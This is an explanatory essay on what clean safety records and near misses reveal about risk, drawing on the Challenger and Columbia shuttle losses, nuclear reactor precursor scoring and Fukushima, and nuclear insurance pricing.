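The Space Shuttle, NASA's reusable crewed spacecraft, flew 24 times between April 1981 and January 1986 and brought every crew home. On January 28, 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters that lift the shuttle off the ground. Engineers had found signs of heat in such joints after more than half of the earlier flights. The clean record therefore included a long series of near misses, which the people in charge came to treat as further evidence of safety.

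### What twenty-four successes were worth

NASA's engineers and managers disagreed about the chance of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000, according to *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix that the physicist Richard Feynman wrote for the report of the presidential commission he served on. At the managers' rate, Feynman pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

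The first 24 flights did almost nothing to settle this. If each flight is an independent trial, the chance of 24 successes is:

if the managers were right: 0.99999^24 = 99.98%

if the engineers were right: 0.99^24 = 78.6%

The likelihood ratio is 1.27 in the managers' favour. Somebody who started at even odds should have been 56% confident in the managers' figure by January 1986. Reaching 95% would have taken 294 flights without a loss. The shuttle made nine flights in 1985, its busiest year according to Scientific American's *Truckin' Up to Low Earth Orbit, Part 2*. At that pace, 294 flights would have taken about 33 years.

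The loss of Challenger then favoured the engineers' figure by 1,000 to 1. Across all 25 flights, the ratio is still 786 to 1.

After 24 safe flights, the 95% upper bound on the risk of a fatal accident was 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 12% per flight. Even if the risk had been 10% per flight, the shuttle would have had an 8% chance of completing all 24 without a fatal accident.

Managers could have defended a much lower figure only with evidence from outside the shuttle's own record, and the best such evidence was against it. Feynman describes a study by the range safety officer, who counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier rockets. Some of those failures were early problems with new designs, so Feynman suggested a rate of 1 in 50 for mature rockets, and perhaps slightly below 1 in 100 with special care over parts and inspection. The shuttle had two boosters, so even at 1 in 100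 for each, the boosters alone would destroy a shuttle on about one flight in 50. A shuttle that dangerous would have had a 62% chance of 24 clean flights, so those flights were no reason to think that NASA had improved on other rockets by a factor of 2,000.

NASA argued in a 1985 document, which Feynman quotes, that the shuttle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people. He could not tell whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. He also noted that a real risk of 1 in 100,000 would produce nothing but perfect flights, whereas a larger risk would produce troubles and near failures. The boosters had already had many of these.

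### The damage inside the booster joints

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, with the secondary ring as a backup for the primary. A layer of putty kept the hot gas away from both. Similar rings sealed the joint at the nozzle. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

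The first warning came in 1977, before any shuttle flew. Thiokol filled a booster case with high-pressure water and found that the joints opened slightly under load, although they were designed to close. This could leave the secondary ring with nothing to press against. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, called the design unacceptable and warned in a 1978 memo of "catastrophic failure". In December 1982 NASA formally stopped counting the secondary ring as a reliable backup. NASA's own rules required such a backup, so it waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers later testified that they had still believed the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases.

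Seal damage was unusually easy to detect for an accident precursor. The boosters parachuted into the sea and crews towed them back for reuse, so engineers could take the joints apart and inspect the seals. They did this for 23 of the 24 flights; the boosters from the other flight sank. The commission's table of anomalies shows seal erosion, gas leaking past a seal, or signs of heat on a seal for 14 of the 23.

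| Flight | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Left it out of the next flight's readiness review |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion of primary rings in two joints | Accepted further erosion, up to a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot behind primary rings, and the first heat damage to a secondary ring | Called the condition undesirable "but acceptable" |
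| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches; the secondary had lost 0.032 | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each later flight |

The argument for accepting erosion was that a ring would still seal after losing the most rubber a jet of gas could remove. Thiokol calculated that maximum as 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. A later test showed a ring sealing with 0.125 inches missing. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, compared this with the worst erosion yet seen in a joint between segments, 0.053 inches, and told the commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half.

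Feynman objected to this use of "margin" because the rings were not supposed to erode. He wrote that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load, the design has failed, and the bridge does not have a safety factor of three. He also criticized the formula that engineers used to predict erosion. They had fitted it to scattered data, with some points at twice the predicted value and others at half, so the formula alone could be expected to produce errors of that size.

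Erosion on flight 51-B was nearly twice the supposed maximum, which should have ended the argument. The calculation had assumed that the ring would seal before it eroded, but when a ring fails to seal, gas keeps flowing around it and removes far more rubber. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the other joints too. Mulloy replied that the ring had probably been faulty from the start and that putty had hidden the fault during a leak test. The remedy was to run the test at a higher pressure.

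The leak test was a likely cause of the O-ring erosion. It forced air through the putty, leaving holes that later directed jets of hot gas onto the rings. The Presidential Commission found damage in the nozzle joints on 12% of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, 56% after NASA raised it to 100, and 88% at 200. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol admitted knowing that higher pressure could have this effect.

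### How a warning became normal

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept a warning sign because nothing bad has followed it. When engineers first see erosion, they recognise it as a departure from the design, analyse it and decide that one more flight is acceptable. If that flight goes well, the next erosion they see matches something they have already accepted, and they need a reason to object to it.

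NASA's reviews concentrated on anomalies that fell outside the "data base" of earlier flights. Each safe flight with a damaged O-ring added to that data base and widened the range of damage that no longer needed an explanation.

Vaughan argued that most managers followed the rules and that each decision looked reasonable to the people making it. She rejected the view that they had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. The waivers and written justifications fit her account well. The Presidential Commission was harsher, concluding that NASA and Thiokol had accepted a growing risk because they "got away with it last time", and that a briefing at headquarters in August 1985 had contained enough detail to require a fix before the next flight. The two views are partly compatible, since people can follow a procedure faithfully and still ignore what it reveals.

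Some engineers did not come to see the damage as normal. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol wrote that if a primary O-ring failed in a joint between segments, as one had in a nozzle joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. His colleague Robert Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but when asked whether he had said so, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

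The warnings also lost detail as they moved up to senior management. After flight 51-C, Thiokol named low temperature as a factor in an 18-page analysis. The version that reached NASA's top-level review was one page long and did not mention temperature. On January 23, 1986, five days before the Challenger launch, staff at Marshall mistakenly marked the seal problem as closed in the tracking system, so the final review did not treat it as an open constraint.

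### What the seal data showed on the eve of the launch

The forecast for launch morning was 31°F. The coldest previous launch, flight 51-C, had been at 53°F. On the night of January 27, NASA and Thiokol staff discussed in a three-hour conference call whether cold would harm the seals. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints an account of the call by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, from their 1989 paper on predicting the failure. The participants looked at a plot of the seven flights with damage in the joints between segments. The points formed a rough U, with the most damaged rings at the cold and warm ends, and the participants concluded that past flights showed no effect of temperature.

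The plot left out the 16 inspected flights without such damage because people thought those flights added no useful information. Simonoff (1999) lists all 23 flights, and the pattern is easy to see when the missing 16 are included.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights inspected | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–81°F | 19 | 3 |

If damage had nothing to do with temperature, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 1 in 253. Finding this pattern requires data from the undamaged flights, because the damaged flights alone show how many rings were damaged on each flight but not how often damage occurred at each temperature. Almost all the undamaged flights were warm, which made them some of the best evidence available about the danger of cold.

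Tests that Thiokol reported in June 1985 also provided a physical explanation. Engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart to imitate the joint opening at ignition. At 100°F the ring kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

How dangerous was a launch at 31°F? A committee reviewing NASA's methods after the accident worked through the question as an example in the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*. It first fitted a curve to the record of erosion in the joints between segments, which at the leak-test pressure then in use was:

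log(p/(1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t

Here p is the chance that a given primary ring erodes and t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. The curve gives about 3% at 70°F, 33% at 53°F and 95% at 31°F. The last figure lies far outside the data, and its 90% interval runs from 50% to 100%. (The committee found no clear effect of leak-test pressure on these joints once it had allowed for temperature, so the pressure explanation holds up better for the nozzle.)

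The committee then followed the damage through the joint, much as nuclear engineers do when they put numbers on near-accidents.

| Step | Chance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The primary ring erodes | 95% | The curve above, at 31°F |
| Gas gets past the eroded ring | 29% | 7 of 24 eroded rings |
| The secondary ring erodes too | 29% | 2 of 7 cases |
| The secondary ring fails | Unknown | It had never happened |

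The probabilities of the first three steps multiply to about 8% per joint. If an eroded secondary ring fails a quarter of the time, the chance of losing at least one of the six joints is 11%, near the top of the committee's own 90% interval of 1% to 12%. If Boisjoly's "jump ball" means one half, the chance is 22%. Even if the secondary ring failed only once in 100 times, the chance would be about 1 in 210, hundreds of times the managers' figure. These estimates vary widely, but all are high enough that the uncertainty about the last step matters very little for the decision.

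Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley reached a similar answer with their own model. They estimated that a catastrophic joint failure had at least a 13% chance of happening at 31°F and about a 2% chance at 60°F, so waiting for a 60°F day would have removed most of the danger.

These analysts already knew which part had failed and which variable to examine. In January 1986, the putty, the leak test and the fit of the metal parts were also suspected. Still, the call was already about cold. Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching below 53°F, and their managers overruled them. The officials who made the final decision did not know about that advice or the recent history of the seals. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known.

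### NASA's later estimate and the loss of Columbia

In 2011, as the shuttle programme was ending, NASA's safety office at the Johnson Space Center used thirty years of experience to estimate how dangerous the early flights had been. According to the newspaper *Florida Today*, quoted in Westgard's *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (2011), the office put the chance of losing the shuttle at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, including Challenger's last. Both figures are just below the 12% upper bound implied by the 24 clean flights.

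The flight record can't show whether NASA's later estimate of the risk is too high. On that estimate, the shuttle had only a 7% chance of getting through its first 24 flights, but the chance of exactly 24 successes followed by a loss is 0.71%, close to the 0.79% on the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. The record does rule out the managers' figure, on which the chance is 0.001%.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), a NASA analysis, shows that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps over the life of the programme, rather than steadily with each flight, as engineers often expect of a new machine. The risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had fixed its main sources, and it fell substantially only after accidents had made those sources obvious. Each successful flight could make people more confident without making the joint any less dangerous.

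After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joints, and the shuttle flew 87 more times without a loss. On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank during launch and hit Columbia's left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned on February 1, and the seven people on board died.

Foam had been falling off the shuttle's external tank since the first flight, although the design rules did not allow it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which it had usable pictures. Managers had come to see the resulting damage as something to repair between flights. Two shuttle flights before Columbia's last, foam from the same part of the tank struck a booster, and NASA kept flying.

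The large number of harmless foam strikes was misleading, because most of the pieces were small. The piece that hit Columbia came from a ramp near the front of the tank, and the board knew of only six earlier flights on which that ramp had shed foam. Surviving all six rules out, with 95% confidence, only a chance of disaster above 39% on each such flight. Concern about the shuttle's heat protection was also long-standing. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* says that its author, a risk analyst, chose to study the heat-resistant tiles in 1988 after the head of NASA's mission-safety office and several astronauts told her that they worried about them.

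### How people judge a near miss

In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decisions about risk, tested whether people in general make the mistake that NASA made. They asked students, NASA staff and space-industry contractors to assess Chris, the fictional manager of an uncrewed space mission. Short of time, Chris had skipped a peer review and an investigation of a possible design flaw. Everyone read about the same decisions, but with one of three endings. In the first, the mission succeeded. In the second, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft kept working because of how it happened to be aligned with the sun. In the third, it happened to be aligned the other way and was lost.

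Participants rated Chris about as highly after the near miss as after the plain success, and lower after the failure. The near miss differed from the failure only by luck. If anything, it should have lowered his rating, because it proved that the flaw he had declined to investigate was real.

In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on through a likely dust storm. All learned that a severe storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About 75% of this group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

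Both groups said the risk was 40%, so the near misses had changed how willing people were to take the risk but not their estimate of it. Doubting the figure because of the earlier storms would have been sensible if it were a rough guess, but the drivers' answers showed no such doubt. A simulated rover has no crew, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a real launch, though the direction matches what happened with the seals and the foam.

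### When surviving damage is evidence of robustness

The managers' reasoning had some basis. Machines often survive damage that their designers hoped to avoid, and repeated survival is evidence of tolerance for that damage that undamaged flights can't provide. Suppose that damage to a robust joint leads to disaster once in 1,000 flights, and damage to a fragile one once in 10. Fourteen damaged flights without a disaster favour the robust joint by (0.999/0.9)^14, or 4.3 to 1. This is stronger evidence than the 1.27 to 1 that all 24 flights provided for the managers' estimate.

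The same flights also showed that damage was common, however. The chance of losing a shuttle this way is the chance of damage multiplied by the chance that damage leads to disaster. The seals showed damage or heat on 14 of 23 flights, or 61%. Surviving 14 such flights puts a 95% upper bound of 19% on the second factor. Multiplying the two gives 12%, the same bound that anyone could have got by counting safe flights without opening a single joint. The rule of three shows why. The 14 cancels:

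14/23 × 3/14 = 3/23

Survival alone therefore can't show that a damaged system is safer than its clean record already suggests. To justify a lower estimate of the risk, engineers have to put an upper limit on the chance that damage leads to disaster, by understanding how the damage grows and measuring how much of it the part can take.

Thiokol had measured how much rubber a ring could lose and still seal, but it had tested rings with a piece already cut out. In flight, a ring might have to seal while gas was still eroding it. Boisjoly described this as a race between sealing and eroding, and nobody had measured which would happen first at 31°F. Understanding a margin properly also means being able to predict the worst damage to expect. The damage on flight 51-B exceeded the prediction, and one such flight is enough to show that the understanding was wrong.

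For a clean record to be useful evidence, conditions also have to stay within the range the system has already survived. The conditions for the booster joints kept changing. NASA switched to a different putty in 1983 after the manufacturer of the original stopped making it, raised the leak-test pressure in steps, and finally launched in temperatures 22 degrees colder than on any previous flight. Twenty-four safe flights at 53°F or above might have justified a twenty-fifth at 60°F, but they were very weak evidence that one at 31°F would be safe.

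Feynman's discussion of the shuttle's main engines shows what a better argument would require. Tests had found cracks in the turbine blades of a fuel pump. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft engines, treated any crack in a blade as a failure. NASA came to count only a complete break, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. NASA reasoned that cracks grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them between flights and replace the blades.

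Feynman conceded that this might be true. Three engines had run for long periods with a few cracked blades, and none had broken. The FAA was considering whether to allow for the time a crack takes to grow, but only where engineers had analysed it carefully with known models, within a known range of experience and with thoroughly tested materials. The shuttle's engines met none of those conditions. NASA had nevertheless limited the blades' running time to 1,375 seconds, even though a test had already found a crack at that point. Some later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds. Feynman thought a safety factor of two should mean stopping at half the running time of the samples that failed soonest.

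## Nuclear reactors and the counting of near-accidents

By 1975, standard water-cooled power reactors in the United States had run for some 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without melting any fuel. From that record, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a meltdown is about 1.5% per reactor-year. The country expected to have about 100 reactors by 1980, so the record was consistent with a rate as high as one or two meltdowns a year. That bound was too loose to help decide whether to build the reactors, and tightening it by waiting would have required running them first. Nuclear engineers instead tried to work out the chance of a meltdown from smaller failures that had already happened.

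### Estimating an accident that had never happened

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to make the estimate. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, from the American Nuclear Society, describes a meeting at which the commission's adviser Stephen Hanauer found Rasmussen's plan persuasive but wondered whether they dared attempt it yet. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over the project and published the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400, in 1975.

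Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it melts if cooling fails for long enough. Reactors have several safety systems to prevent this, and nearly every path to a meltdown requires more than one of them to fail. An event tree starts with a first failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works back to the possible causes, such as broken valves, dead motors and operator errors, which are common enough to count.

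Here is a much simplified reactor with made-up numbers. It loses outside power once in 25 years. Two diesel generators then start up, and each has a 5% chance of failing. If both fail, there is a 4% chance that the last backup, a steam-driven pump, won't keep the fuel cool until the power returns. The yearly chance of core damage by this path is:

0.04 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.000004, or 4 in a million

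Engineers can measure the 5% failure rate by starting diesels a few hundred times, without waiting for a meltdown. But multiplying the two diesels' failure rates gives the chance that both fail only if they fail independently. If both draw on the same contaminated fuel, they fail together, and that chance is 5% instead of 0.25%, or twenty times higher.

WASH-1400 followed thousands of such paths and estimated the total chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, roughly 300 times lower than the bound from the clean record. Rasmussen's team conceded that nobody could prove the list of paths was complete, but thought their systematic search made it unlikely that they had missed an important one.

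The executive summary went further and put the chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. The committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticised the summary's "soothing tones". The NRC disavowed the summary two months before a reactor core melted in Pennsylvania. The agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, recounts this history in the NRC's web page *The Reactor Safety Study*.

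### A rehearsal for Three Mile Island

The same kind of accident had begun earlier at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. On September 24, 1977, its steam generators lost their water supply. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to let off the pressure, as it should, but then stuck open. According to the NRC, pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes. The operators worked out what was wrong and shut off the leak. The reactor had been running at only about 9% of full power, and the fuel was unharmed.

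On March 28, 1979, the Three Mile Island plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, also lost its feedwater. The same kind of valve stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Water equal to over a third of the cooling system's capacity escaped in the first 100 minutes, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The emergency pumps could have replaced the water, but the operators cut them back because an instrument reading made the system seem too full. About half the core melted.

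Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox had studied the Davis-Besse event. In early 1978, one of them warned colleagues that operators must leave the emergency pumps running, and that the same sequence at full power might have uncovered the core. The company did not get this warning to operators before the Three Mile Island accident. Newspapers later reported that the analyses might have prevented the accident or made it much less serious, and the NRC memo *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* records that the agency's staff were asked about this. Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, later wrote an account of both events titled *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

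The people involved noticed the precursor, recorded it and analysed it correctly, but their work prevented nothing. A log of precursors reduces the risk only if somebody acts on the entries.

Three Mile Island was also evidence against WASH-1400's estimate of the total risk of a core melt, which was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. American reactors had run for at most about 600 reactor-years by then. At the estimated rate, the chance of a core melt in that time was 3%. At 1 in 1,000 it would have been 45%, so the accident favoured the higher rate by about 15 to 1. But the accident also restored the credibility of the study's method. As Wellock notes, WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk, and these had caused the core to melt.

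### How the NRC scores a near-accident

The NRC now looks systematically for events like the one at Davis-Besse. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* begins with the reports that plants have to file when certain things go wrong. Staff screen every report and analyse the events that might be precursors. Sometimes they can use a risk evaluation NRC inspectors have already done. Otherwise they run the event through a computer model of the plant, built from event trees and fault trees like Rasmussen's. According to a 2021 draft report to Congress, attached to Hanson's *Policy Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet* (2021), 68 such models covered all 94 reactors then operating.

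Some events, such as a loss of outside power, start an accident sequence. For these, the analysts compute the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the core. They treat whatever failed as certain to fail and leave everything else at its usual chance of failing. Suppose the simplified reactor loses outside power while one diesel is broken. The other diesel has a 5% chance of failing and the last backup has a 4% chance, so the event scores 2 in 1,000, even if the other diesel in fact started at once.

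Other events are only conditions, such as a diesel generator that turns out to have been broken for three months while the outside power stayed on. The score is then the increase in the chance of core damage over those months. The chance of losing outside power in three months is 1%, and the broken generator raises the chance of core damage after such a loss from 1 in 10,000 to 20 in 10,000. The score is 1% of the difference, or about 2 in 100,000.

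The same broken diesel generator therefore scores a hundred times higher if the power fails. The difference is reasonable, because a power failure had only a 1% chance of happening in those three months and would have left the plant much closer to an accident.

| Score | NRC's term | Colour, if it comes from an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or more | Significant precursor | Red |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Important precursor | Red |
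| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Precursor | Yellow |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Precursor | White |
| Below 1 in a million | Not a precursor | Green |

Davis-Besse also later produced one of the best-known significant precursors. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining was holding back the pressure. NRC analysts scored this, together with weaknesses in the emergency cooling, at about 6 in 1,000. Part of that score rested on judgement, because nobody had run a reactor with such a hole before and there was no data on how long the lining would last. The shuttle's secondary O-ring had presented the same difficulty.

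Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, describes 165 event reports from 2024. Staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24, nine of which were precursors. A tenth precursor, a diesel failure at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, came from an inspection because the plant had filed no event report on it. Six of the ten involved emergency diesels, though one failed diesel at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania counts twice because it served two reactors.

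Whether an event counts as a precursor depends partly on what kind of event it is. Waterford also had a transformer fire in March 2024 that shut down the reactor and cut outside power to half of its safety equipment. The fire scored 6 in a million, which would have been high enough for a broken pump to count. But for events that start an accident sequence, each plant has its own threshold, and Waterford's was 18 in a million, so the fire didn't count.

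Over the ten years to 2024 the programme found 74 precursors, the lowest ten-year total in its history. Hunter takes the lack of a rising trend as a sign that the plants' risk management and the NRC's oversight are working. That inference is reasonable for the common, low-scoring events, but two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk, and two events are too few for any test to find a trend. The NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026, a few months after stating that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal 2025 met its criteria for an "abnormal occurrence", a category that draws on significant precursors.

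The scores measure hazard and are a poor guide to how well operators do their work. In May 2024 an operator at Watts Bar in Tennessee closed the wrong valve and disabled one of two emergency cooling trains while the other was out for maintenance. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later. That left little time for anything else to go wrong, so the event fell below the threshold. But anyone judging how that control room works would still want to know about the error and what allowed it.

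### What a sum of scores is worth

Suppose a group of reactors has run for 100 reactor-years without core damage but with three precursors, scored at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Adding the scores and dividing by the exposure gives an estimate of the rate of core damage:

(0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.00001) / 100 = 0.0000111, or about 1.1 in 100,000 per reactor-year

The upper bound from the clean record alone is 2.95%, about 2,700 times higher than the estimate from precursors. Comparing a bound with an estimate overstates the gap a little, but even the Jeffreys estimate of 0.5% is about 450 times higher.

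Three events contain too little information to explain the extra precision. Nearly all of it comes from the scores, which depend on the model of the plant and its data on pumps, valves and diesels. If the remaining safeguards were ten times as likely to fail as the model assumed, the correct scores and the resulting estimate would be ten times higher. The 100 clean reactor-years would not reveal the mistake, since a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would produce the same clean record 99% of the time.

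Even with perfect scores, 90% of the estimate comes from one event, the largest precursor. Seeing one such event in 100 reactor-years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 per 100 reactor-years. The estimate could therefore be as low as 1.4 in a million or as high as 57 in a million. In the real American record, two events likewise make up most of the ten-year total.

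Adding scores also counts some of the risk more than once. The simplified reactor's true risk is 4 in a million a year. If every loss of outside power scored 1 in 10,000, the scores would add up to that risk in the long run. But analysts raise the score to 2 in 1,000 when one diesel fails during the event, and they don't lower it to zero when both diesels start. As a result, the scores for this reactor's power losses would average 19 in a million a year, nearly five times the true risk, even without the scores for diesels found broken while outside power was available.

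There is a good reason to ignore the successes, because an analyst who took account of everything that happened would have to score each event as 0 or 1, and the record would look clean again. The NRC mostly uses the scores to rank events or compare one decade with another, and double counting does little harm there as long as the amount of it stays about the same. But the sum needs correcting before it is used to estimate how often cores will melt.

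Other errors push the estimate down. Events that fall below the threshold or go unreported add nothing to it. A path missing from the model also adds nothing, however dangerous it is, so this error has no upper limit.

### Fukushima and the paths outside the model

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the plant's emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami far higher than the plant's defences flooded the site, including most of the generators and electrical equipment. The cores of three reactors melted over the next few days.

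At Fukushima, as in the simplified example, outside power failed, the diesels failed, and the last backup wasn't enough. The model treats these failures as independent and multiplies their chances, but at Fukushima one wave caused most of them. Suppose that once in 1,000 years a flood hits the simplified reactor, knocks out the outside power and both diesels, and leaves the last backup with an even chance of failing. Flooding then adds 500 in a million to the yearly risk, compared with 4 in a million for the path in the model. Decades of careful records of diesels failing to start would not reveal the flood risk.

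The danger was conceivable. WASH-1400 had considered earthquakes and floods, and in 1999 a storm had flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant in France. In the 1990s the NRC asked American plants to examine their exposure to hazards from outside. According to the draft report to Congress attached to Hanson's response sheet, earthquakes and fires contributed substantially to the risk at most plants, and in some cases as much as all the internal failures together. But only 15% of the studies of high winds, floods and similar hazards used a probabilistic model. Without such a model, a flood that nearly caused an accident would have been hard to score.

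Counting actual accidents is one way to avoid depending on a model. By 2011, power reactors worldwide had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years, with core melts at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Those three accidents give a rate of 1 in 5,000 reactor-years, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700. WASH-1400's figure of 1 in 20,000 is just inside the interval, but if it were correct, the chance of three or more accidents in that time would have been only 4%. Counting melted reactors instead gives five in 15,000 reactor-years, but the three at Fukushima shared a cause, so they are not independent.

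In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette collected 174 nuclear accidents and incidents since 1946, including many much smaller than a meltdown, and measured each by its cost. They estimated the current rate of events costing at least $20 million at about 0.003 per reactor-year, or just over one a year worldwide. The costs are heavy-tailed, with a Pareto exponent of only 0.55, and Fukushima accounts for about 60% of the total cost.

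As a rough calculation from such a curve, if Fukushima cost about $160 billion, or 8,000 times the $20 million minimum, about one event in 140 should cost at least as much. At 1.2 events a year, there would be an even chance of another event that costly within about 80 years. If the exponent were 0.7, the period would be about 310 years.

There are reasonable objections to using the accident list this way. It includes old designs and, in Chernobyl's case, a type of reactor that other countries didn't build. Operators also changed their plants after each major accident, and Wheatley and his co-authors found that the rate of events had dropped, especially after Chernobyl. The cost of an accident also depends partly on political decisions, such as how many people to evacuate and for how long. These are good reasons to expect the future to be safer than the list suggests. But they don't justify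 going back to the much lower figures from plant models, because the list includes accidents that modellers failed to foresee and so couldn't model.

Precursor scores are most useful for identifying which parts of a plant are weakening. It is probably best to treat them as estimates of the risk from known paths to an accident, and to add an allowance for other paths based mainly on accident history. An AI developer that wanted to score its own precursors, such as those OpenAI found in its records in 2026, would have neither a history of catastrophes nor a tested model of how its remaining safeguards might fail.

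### Refunds for years without losses

Insurers have to price the remaining uncertainty. In the United States, the NRC explains, a single pool of companies called American Nuclear Insurers writes all the liability cover for nuclear plants. Under its Industry Credit Rating Plan, the pool puts part of each year's premiums into a reserve, pays claims from it, and returns what is left to the policyholders about ten years later. The refund depends on the losses of all the plants in the plan, so one plant's clean record has little effect on how much it gets back.

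As an invented example, suppose a plant pays a $1 million premium, of which $700,000 goes into the reserve, and claims from across the industry use up a tenth of the reserve. The plant gets back $630,000 a decade later, but pays the full premium every year in the meantime.

The insurers can pay a refund after a year that turned out to be cheap without changing their minds about the risk. A discount would mean that they expected next year to be safer because the past years were clean. Still, the price is an imperfect guide to what they believe, since a pool without competitors is under less pressure to offer discounts.

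The ten-year wait allows time for harm to be detected. Cancers can appear decades after exposure to radiation, and some claims made in the 2010s concerned exposures in the 1960s, so a year that looks clean when it ends may still lead to claims. For this reason, the draft report to Congress cautions that the pool's past claims may not indicate its future ones, and adds that the delay makes the reserve more important. It also lists 243 incidents up to 2018 that cost the pool about $371 million in expenses, mostly legal. Ten class actions accounted for about 78% of that.

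In the late 1960s, property insurers had to consider whether a good record justified a discount. Over eleven years of cover, losses and expenses had used up only a little over half of the premiums. McClure wrote in *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance* that this would have called for lower rates if the insurers had held thousands of ordinary policies. But they held a small number, some of them enormous, and a meltdown could cost many millions "in literally one second". He argued that without a big loss the results *had* to be excellent, or the companies backing the pools would start to leave. The insurers expected good years whether or not their rates were high enough.

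In McClure's example, insuring a typical power reactor against the nuclear hazard costs 28.9 cents a year per $100 of cover. That would pay for the complete loss of the plant about once in 350 years, ignoring expenses and smaller losses. WASH-1400 would soon estimate one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. The two figures measure different things, since many accidents short of a meltdown can damage a reactor, but the insurers evidently didn't set their prices on the assumption that eleven good years had shown the risk to be tiny. They based the nuclear charge on the reactor's type, use, power and containment. An engineer inspected the plant first, and if a later inspection found a dangerous machine that the owner refused to take out of service, the insurers could suspend the cover immediately.

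Even so, these prices are weak evidence about the worst accidents, because the insurers don't pay for most of the damage. In 1966 the pools covered liability up to $74 million per plant, the government covered the next $486 million, and the law capped the total at $560 million. Today, if an accident at one reactor uses up the first layer of insurance, the owners of all the reactors have to contribute to the cost.

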